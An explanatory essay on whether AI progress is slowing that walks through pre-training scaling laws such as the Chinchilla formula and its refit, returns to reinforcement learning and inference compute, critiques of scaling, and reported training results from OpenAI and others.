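# Is AI progress slowing? The evidence for limits to scaling

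## How language models are scaled, and five things "slowing" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do programs that write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Since about 2020, developers have improved the models largely by scaling, which means making them bigger, training them on more text and using more computation.

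People have long disputed whether scaling is running out, and the dispute is confusing because "slowing" covers several claims that need different evidence. In November 2026, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the latest report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI as finding that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". But a technology can lose money while it improves quickly, and a "limit" might be a shortage of electricity or a mathematical barrier, which are largely unrelated.

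### From raw text to an answer

Most companies keep their training methods secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published every stage of its model Olmo 3. That makes it a convenient example, though it is small by 2026 standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) starts with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed about 85% of them, including spam, adult content, documents of unsuitable length and those not in English. Deleting copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The team then added academic papers, computer code and mathematics pages, and drew a training mix that favoured the better material and repeated some of it.

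A model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a number. The Olmo collection contained about 9 trillion tokens, and the training mix contained 5.9 trillion.

Olmo 3 is a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. At each position in a text, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the positions before it, then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters.

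Pre-training is the long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. The training program computes the model's probabilities for the next token at each position in passages of text, compares them with the token that actually followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Olmo 3's pre-training repeated this more than 600,000 times, in batches of about 8 million tokens, for a total of 5.5 trillion tokens.

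Researchers measure a model's success by its loss, the average error of these predictions. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale (the loss is its logarithm). A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it faced eight equally likely tokens. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" will continue. The loss due to this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

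Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For Olmo 3 that is 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. All the training stages took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $2.75 million. The dollar figure covers one run of a finished recipe and excludes the research that went into developing that recipe.

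A pre-trained model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions well. Ettinger and colleagues therefore trained their model further, first on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers. After that, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. For a mathematics problem, the checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the training program discards the group because there is no difference in scores to learn from.

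In reinforcement learning, unlike in pre-training, the model has to write its own training text, which takes additional compute. Attempts by the Olmo reasoning model averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about five times as much chip capacity as updating the parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts the compute used to generate each attempt as well as the compute used to train on it.

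Most of those 10,000 tokens are chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model also reasons this way when a user asks a question, but its parameters then stay fixed. It produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next. The computation this requires is called inference compute. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token chain of thought takes about fifty times as much inference compute as a direct reply of 200 tokens. Developers increasingly make the amount of reasoning adjustable. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each offer three levels of reasoning effort. The company produced these levels by penalising length to different degrees during reinforcement learning.

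So a developer can add compute in pre-training, in reinforcement learning or when the model is used. If more compute stops improving the model at one of these stages, it may still do so at the others.

### Why developers expected size to help

The expectation came from measurement, with little theory behind it. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grew, while the network's shape (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) had little effect. Simple formulas fitted to such curves are now called scaling laws. The largest runs showed no sign of departing from the curves, though Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

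*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) linked better prediction to useful skills. It introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. The researchers trained it on 300 billion tokens and then gave it tasks such as translation or three-digit arithmetic, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and no change to the parameters. Average scores across 42 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rose steadily with model size, and larger models also gained more from the examples. Some tests of reading comprehension and of drawing inferences from sentences remained hard even for the largest model.

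"Bigger" now means more compute, not necessarily more parameters. Olmo 3 has less than a fifth as many parameters as GPT-3, but its pre-training took over three times as much arithmetic by the six-operations rule.

### Five claims that share a word

People who say that AI is slowing, or that scaling has failed, may mean any of these:

1. AI capability is improving more slowly per year than it did.
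2. Each additional unit of compute yields a smaller improvement.
3. The inputs to scaling, such as text, chips, electricity and money, will run out or cost too much.
4. Some errors will remain however large the models become.
5. The present method cannot reach human-level ability.

To settle whether yearly progress has slowed, researchers have to measure successive models. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from each model's results on many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons.

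How fast AI seems to be progressing depends heavily on the measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. It finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is evidence against the forecasts but not yet evidence of slowing, because a horizon can fall short of a forecast while still growing as fast as before.

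Measuring the returns to compute requires different evidence, such as fitted scaling curves, experiments that vary only compute, and companies' own training records. The weak claim about returns, that each doubling brings only a small gain, has been true from the start. On the 2020 curves, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5%, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the gain from doubling model or data size as a few percent. Developers knew this when they chose to scale. The dispute is over a stronger claim, that a doubling now brings less than the old curves predicted.

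Falling returns also make shortages matter, because if each further gain requires multiplying the inputs, even a large stock runs out quickly. The evidence on shortages covers how much usable text exists, how many chips factories can make, how much power is available, and whether revenue can support the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres). Olmo 3 shows why the stock of text is hard to estimate. Its developers kept fewer than one web document in twenty-five, and they included code in the training mix about three times over. The filtering suggests that usable text is scarce, while the repetition suggests that it can be reused, but neither shows when it will run out.

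Claims about permanent errors rest mainly on mathematical proofs, usually about hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. Unlike a trend line, a proof can cover models of every size, but it holds only for systems that satisfy its assumptions. A proof that errors never vanish is compatible with an error rate of one in ten or one in a billion, so measured rates are also needed. The conclusion also depends heavily on whether the proof allows for abstention, where a model declines to answer. Irreducible loss is separate from hallucination, because a model that cannot guess where somebody's sister lives can still avoid stating a false address.

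Whether the method can reach human-level ability is the hardest of the five to test. The relevant evidence includes proofs about what transformers can compute, controlled experiments on reasoning and, as weaker evidence, expert judgement. Even if models always made some errors, that would not show that they can't reach human level, because people make errors too. A model's success at a task can refute a specific prediction that it would fail, but a failure may reflect only the limits of the current model. The method also keeps changing. GPT-3 was a pre-trained model without the reinforcement learning and long chains of thought that Olmo 3 has. So someone who said in 2020 that predicting text would never be enough and someone who says in 2026 that language models now solve the problems in question could both be right.

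### Progress per year and progress per unit of compute

The two claims that people confuse most often are the ones about yearly pace and about returns to compute. They are related by a simple product:

gain per year = gain per tenfold increase in effective compute × number of tenfold increases per year

Effective compute here means the number of operations the chips perform multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed falls by half, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

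Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to some score. In the first year, a company goes from 1 unit of compute to 10 without changing its methods, and gains 10 points with 9 extra units. In the second year, it goes from 10 units to 100 and also finds methods that make each unit ten times as effective. Effective compute rises a hundredfold, and the company gains 20 points with 90 extra units. Yearly progress has doubled, but the gain per extra unit has fallen from about 1.1 points to about 0.2.

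The stronger claim about returns could also be true without the pace slowing. If each tenfold increase in the second year brought only 7 points, the company would still gain 14, more than the year before.

Conversely, progress can slow sharply while the curve relating performance to compute stays the same. Suppose that in the third year money is tight, compute only triples, and nobody finds a better method. The score then rises by less than 5 points.

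A recent METR study describes a case in which the pace of AI progress changed for reasons other than the supply of compute. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR spent eleven weeks on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models at Anthropic, which makes Claude. It found that the benchmark performance of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research, but called that figure uncertain. The finding covers one company and rests on benchmarks, so it does not contradict what Naam reports about work at OpenAI and Google. But it shows why compute alone is not enough to measure how fast capability is growing.

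### Slowing by choice

Yearly progress can also fall because developers choose to slow down. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen safety and security, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

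Other proposals would involve the whole industry. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had suggested using perplexity to measure a coordinated slowdown. If developers agreed to hold perplexity at some level, the loss of new models would stop falling, which would look the same on a chart as a method that had stopped working.

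Of the five claims, a pause of this kind bears only on the one about pace per year. Telling a pause from a limit requires knowing what happened to the inputs. A gap between models is weak evidence about scaling if the company had the chips and the money but left them idle or used them for something else, whereas it is strong evidence if the company trained a much larger model and saw little improvement. Training records are more useful than announcements here, because a company that had met a technical obstacle would have its own reasons to describe the delay as caution. The distinction is somewhat less clear when a firm cancels a training run because it does not expect to earn back the cost, since the firm chose to stop but did so because of a limit.

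## What fitted scaling curves say about returns to compute

Scaling laws estimate how much a doubling of compute should improve a model, which gives a baseline for judging whether a doubling brings less than it used to. To derive them, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss, and fit a formula to the results. They can then use the formula to estimate a much larger model's loss from its size before training it.

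Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference each have their own curve. The curve for pre-training is the oldest and the best tested.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Every budget had a best size. Smaller models had too few parameters to represent the patterns in the text, and larger ones used up the budget on too little text. The team then fitted one formula to the final losses:

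L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the formula's estimate of the irreducible loss, 1.69, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. The term with A (406.4) is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the term with B (410.7) is the extra loss from training on finite text. The exponents, 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, determine how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

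The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the term for model size is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The same method gives 0.163 for the text term. The predicted loss is therefore about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. This loss corresponds to a perplexity of about seven, which is equivalent on average to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A perfect model would have a perplexity between five and six.

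If a developer uses ten times the compute to make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times as large, the reducible loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. With a hundred times the compute, split the same way, it falls to about 0.12.

The even split was the paper's main practical result, and it contradicted earlier advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate schedule, which sets how parameter adjustments shrink during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, and a run stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a run planned to be short, which distorted the apparent value of additional text. As a result, according to *Agentic Large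 Language Models*, most large models of the time were severely undertrained. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

The 2020 curves were smooth but still a poor guide, because they described results under one training procedure. When the procedure improved, the same compute produced better results.

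### An irreducible loss that nobody observes

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model could remove. But nobody can measure that entropy directly, so the value of E is whatever makes the formula fit best.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked how firm that value was. They recovered 240 of the original runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its point, and fitted the same formula again. Their result was

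L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2,085/D^0.37

The estimated floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, and so had stopped before reaching the best coefficients. The same mistake had produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the exponent in the text term from 0.2849 to 0.28 made matters worse, inflating that term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

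The refit also resolved a contradiction. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, as their other two methods recommended, but the original coefficients implied that they should have used about 70. The new coefficients imply about 20.

The table below applies both formulas to Chinchilla and to larger models, again dividing additional compute evenly.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible part | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible part |
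|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.94 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 10× | 1.86 | 0.17 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 100× | 1.81 | 0.12 | 1.89 | 0.07 |
| 1,000× | 1.78 | 0.09 | 1.86 | 0.05 |

The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself, but their predictions diverge as compute grows. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original formula predicts a loss slightly below the floor in the refit. The refit therefore implies that no amount of compute could reach that loss, even though both formulas were fitted to largely the same experiments. The advice on dividing compute between model size and training data is much firmer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it held up when the original analysis was perturbed in various ways.

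The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and estimated E at about 1.87. Some experiments are too small to locate the floor. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a formula of the Chinchilla type to 136 runs of a model that classifies particle jets. The fit gave an irreducible loss near zero, but they knew the task's irreducible loss was above zero and did not treat the estimate as the true value.

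So nobody can say with much confidence how close current models are to the irreducible loss. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above it under the original formula, but only 0.16 above it under the refit, about a third less.

### Diminishing returns on an unbroken curve

A power law is a formula in which one quantity falls as a fixed power of another. In the worked example, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by less than 0.04. Per unit of compute, the second increase removes only about a fourteenth as much loss as the first.

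A developer whose models followed the fitted curve exactly would still report that each one required far more compute than the last and brought a smaller improvement.

Suppose a developer trained a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, following the same procedure, and got a loss of 1.91 when the formula had predicted 1.86. The extra compute would have produced less than half the expected gain. That would be evidence of a wall and would support the strong claim about falling returns, provided the 0.05 gap was larger than the usual error of such predictions.

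Charts can also make scaling appear to hit a wall when it hasn't. Only the reducible part of the loss, the part above its floor, follows a power law. People often plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, which makes a pure power law a straight line. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that a plot of total loss should instead curve, flattening as it nears the floor. If someone draws a straight line through the early points, later models will have a higher loss than the line predicts, even if the law holds perfectly.

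### Small changes in loss and large changes in ability

A loss of 1.86 instead of 1.94 does not sound like much. Whether it matters depends on which predictions improved.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers by giving the one it rates more probable. If its probability for the correct answer rises from 60% to 90%, the loss on that token falls by 0.41, but the answer stays the same. If the probability rises from 45% to 55%, the loss falls by only 0.20, but the answer changes from wrong to right. The overall loss is an average over a vast number of tokens, most of which matter little, so a small improvement might come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from much better predictions of the few tokens that determine whether a calculation or an argument is correct.

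Chinchilla and Gopher are a real example of this. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and the refit predicts an even smaller gap. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Among similar models, lower loss goes with greater ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared runs that repeated their training text with runs that used paraphrases of it, and found that both kinds fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark results. But at least some of those benchmark results are themselves losses, because the researchers recast tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as text for the model to predict.

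*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that pre-training loss predicted a model's score after extensive reinforcement learning more accurately than its score before. Some of the benefit of better pre-training may therefore appear only after the later stages of training, so tests of a newly pre-trained model may understate the improvement.

### Coveney and Succi on the price of reliability

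In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) make the best-known argument that small exponents imply a hard limit. Both work on computer simulation, where researchers routinely calculate how much computation a given accuracy requires. In a standard second-order method for a one-dimensional problem, doubling the number of grid points cuts the error to a quarter. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, need four times as many samples to halve the error.

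Coveney and Succi use the scaling exponents for language models that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which are 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. They round these up to 0.1, which they call generous. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the resources, and with 0.05 it takes about a million times. They conclude that raising language models to the reliability that science requires is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

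They also propose a cause for the low exponents. They argue that a network must turn well-behaved random inputs into outputs with more frequent extreme values to learn anything useful, and that averages over such outputs converge slowly. They call this a likely candidate for the mechanism. This conjecture might explain the exponents, but it adds no independent evidence for them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the exponents come from a formula without a floor, meaning a term for irreducible loss. Such a formula treats all loss as removable, so it fits the measured points only with a shallower slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* measured the effect on six models from Pythia, a public series of language models. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error of the fit almost ten times as large.

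The Chinchilla formula includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. When compute is divided evenly between model size and training text, the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, falls with an exponent of about 0.15. Halving it then takes about a hundred times the compute, whereas an exponent of 0.05 would require a million times. A hundredfold increase is expensive, but developers have managed increases of that size before. According to Ord, whose work on reinforcement learning is discussed below, each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor.

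A deeper problem is that the argument equates loss with error. A model can be unable to predict exactly how a sentence will be worded and still reliably give the right answer to seven times eight. If loss and error were the same, an irreducible loss of 1.69 would mean that no model could ever answer anything reliably, and Coveney and Succi's conclusion would be far too mild.

Coveney and Succi acknowledge the gap between loss and error. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and note that slight mispredictions are often harmless, particularly in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. They also say that pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. But they argue that the gap would disappear if models had to do quantitative scientific work. That is a fair reason to measure errors on such work directly, but it doesn't justify using the exponents for loss instead.

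Direct measurements on mathematics look much more favourable. On competition problems, some reasoning models have gone from 80% wrong to 20% wrong with a hundred times the inference compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. Coveney and Succi set reasoning models aside. Their worry still has some force for very high reliability, because a curve that runs from 20% to 80% correct doesn't show how much compute it takes to get from 99.9% to 99.99%. They establish that lowering the loss by pre-training alone takes a lot of compute, but not how much a given level of reliability requires. Even a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model completes.

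### Reinforcement learning and its movable ceilings

For reinforcement learning, researchers usually fit the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%. A curve that rises quickly and then levels off is a natural choice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this one:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which training reaches half of the possible gain, and s sets the steepness. The team measured an s of about 2 for its best method in one set of experiments. At that value, training reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. This is faster progress than in pre-training, where a tenfold increase in compute removes less than a third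 of the reducible loss, but it also approaches its limit with much less additional compute.

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). In the largest run, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers tested it regularly on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and compared its prediction with the rest of the run. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the measured curve levelled off near 65%.

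A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when the researchers left out more of the early results. So of two reasonable formulas fitted to the same measurements, one implied that the model would eventually solve every problem and the other that it would stop at two thirds of them.

The ceiling was real for that run, but changing the method moved it. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer chains of thought also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model trained with the same method surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's result using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some changes mainly affected how quickly performance improved, and some methods that looked better at small scale were worse at large scale. A plateau in reinforcement learning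 is therefore evidence about a particular combination of model, problems and method.

Fits from 2026 often have no plateau. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase added the same number of points. That number depended on the size and training of the underlying model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves with and without a plateau to its own runs and found that both kinds explained more than 99% of the variation on average. It attributes this to the plateau typically appearing at amounts of compute that most experiments never reach. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. The straight line must eventually level off because scores cannot exceed 100%, but the measurements do not show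 when.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that reinforcement learning for commercial models scales surprisingly poorly and that most of its benefit comes from enabling models to use longer chains of thought. A November 2025 version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, sets out the evidence, mainly charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

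One pair of charts shows o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning would therefore take about 10,000 times the compute. Another chart supports this estimate, showing that the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3.

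According to Ord, developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in it raises total training compute by about 9%. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which fits this account. But once the two stages use equal compute, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from this source before further gains required large increases in total compute.

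The point about the small starting base is hard to dispute because it is arithmetic. The exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 is less certain. It is based on slopes read from one company's charts, mostly for one competition, and Ord has to assume how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received when he extends the pattern to that model. He also estimates that matching one step between GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. That figure combines the slopes with two older estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute, one of them from a study of board games, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

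The calculation also assumes that the method stays roughly constant, but Khatri and colleagues found that better methods change both how quickly performance improves and how high it can go. Ord concluded that AI would take longer to develop than people had thought. METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic that did not come from faster growth in training compute. This does not contradict Ord's account of compute, but it weakens the inference that progress overall will be slower.

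### Accuracy and the logarithm of inference compute

For many reasoning models, accuracy also rises by about the same number of points each time inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model, grows tenfold. Ord finds that a rise from 20% to 80% for a hundred times the compute, or 30 points per tenfold increase, is fairly common on tests that demand reasoning, including AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. He adds that some combinations of model, technique and test improve more slowly or level off below 80%.

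The simplest case, in which a model makes many separate attempts at each problem, shows how such a pattern can arise. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and almost 100% after a thousand. A problem with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same odds. If a test contains similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts solves a similar number of new problems. The overall score then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, even though the chance of solving any single problem does not. The line flattens when few unsolved problems remain, or when the model has no chance of solving those that do.

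*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the formula that earlier experiments support for this case. If P is the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, then −log P shrinks approximately as a power of k. With an exponent of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, ten times as many attempts would halve −log P, raising a success rate of 20% to 45%. Another tenfold increase would raise it to 67%. The gains in percentage points are nearly equal at first and shrink later.

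This measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. It reflects how useful a model is in practice only when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Without a checker, a user is not much better off with a thousand answers if only one of them is right.

Inference also changes the best way to train. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it minimises loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses. A company that will run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text, because each answer costs less. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits training and repeated attempts together, and as its title indicates, the best model is then one trained on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule prescribes.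 Such a model would look inefficient on a chart of loss against training compute, even though its developer had used its total compute well.

### Outside the fitted range

Every prediction about a future model extrapolates beyond the experiments it is based on, often far beyond. The largest of the nine fixed compute budgets in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Chinchilla took about 200 times as much compute, and even Olmo 3 took over 300 times as much.

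Tests of the Chinchilla formula beyond the runs used to fit it have had mixed results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and used it to predict the higher-compute ones, across gaps of up to 50 times in compute. The formula matched the data well when fitted to all the runs, but its predictions got worse as the gap widened. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* had more success with a modified formula, which stayed accurate for models 2 to 20 times as large as any used in the fit.

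How closely a scaling formula matches the runs used to fit it is a poor guide to its accuracy outside their range. On one large set of runs, *Skaling* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation, yet its error far outside the fitted range was over three times its error inside. The paper's own formula nearly halved the error inside the range but barely reduced it far outside. In another version of the test, the paper's formula was about six times as accurate as Chinchilla's far outside the range. Which formula extrapolates better evidently depends on the runs used for fitting.

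*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. The paper itself reports regular curves among carefully tuned models with only a few million parameters, but it also advises caution in extending them.

Scaling curves sometimes mispredict for an identifiable reason. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each piece of text only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. *InfoLaw* (2026) studied training on text of mixed quality with some repetition, and fitted an ordinary power law to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Larger models had a higher loss than the law predicted, but a formula that allowed for quality and repetition came much closer. The larger models had run short of fresh text, which a developer who saw only the power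 law's predictions and the actual losses might mistake for a failure of scaling.

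## Whether pre-training stalled between 2023 and 2025

Small experiments can't show whether the curves fitted to their results hold for the largest models. Checking this requires the laboratories' own training records, and until late 2026 outsiders had little more than press reports.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, which staff called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at writing code. Bloomberg added a few days later that a new version of Google's Gemini had disappointed people inside Google, and that Anthropic's largest planned Claude model was running late. That same week Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pre-training had levelled off. In December he told a conference that pre-training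 in its current form would end, because compute kept growing but there was only one internet to train on. By November 2025 he was describing 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research.

In Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the idea of language models scaling into human-level AI "just a fantasy". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall" without elaborating. The evidence was thin on both sides because the stories about Orion relied on unnamed insiders and the denials came from people who were raising money.

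OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model yet. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, estimated that it used about 10 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, its standard model, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within months. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was then getting more improvement for its money from reinforcement learning. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with the next generation.

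These events fit two explanations. A tenfold increase in pre-training compute may have improved models less than earlier scaling curves predicted, so OpenAI stopped buying more. Or the improvement may have roughly matched the prediction, but reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve models for the time being.

### The losses OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It charts the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text. A base model is the product of pre-training, before reinforcement learning.

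The chart's unit is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Microsoft later tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's permission. The last column of the table converts each loss into perplexity.

| Base model | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 2.5 |
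| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | close to MAI-2 Base | about 2.3 |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 mainly because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than web pages, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

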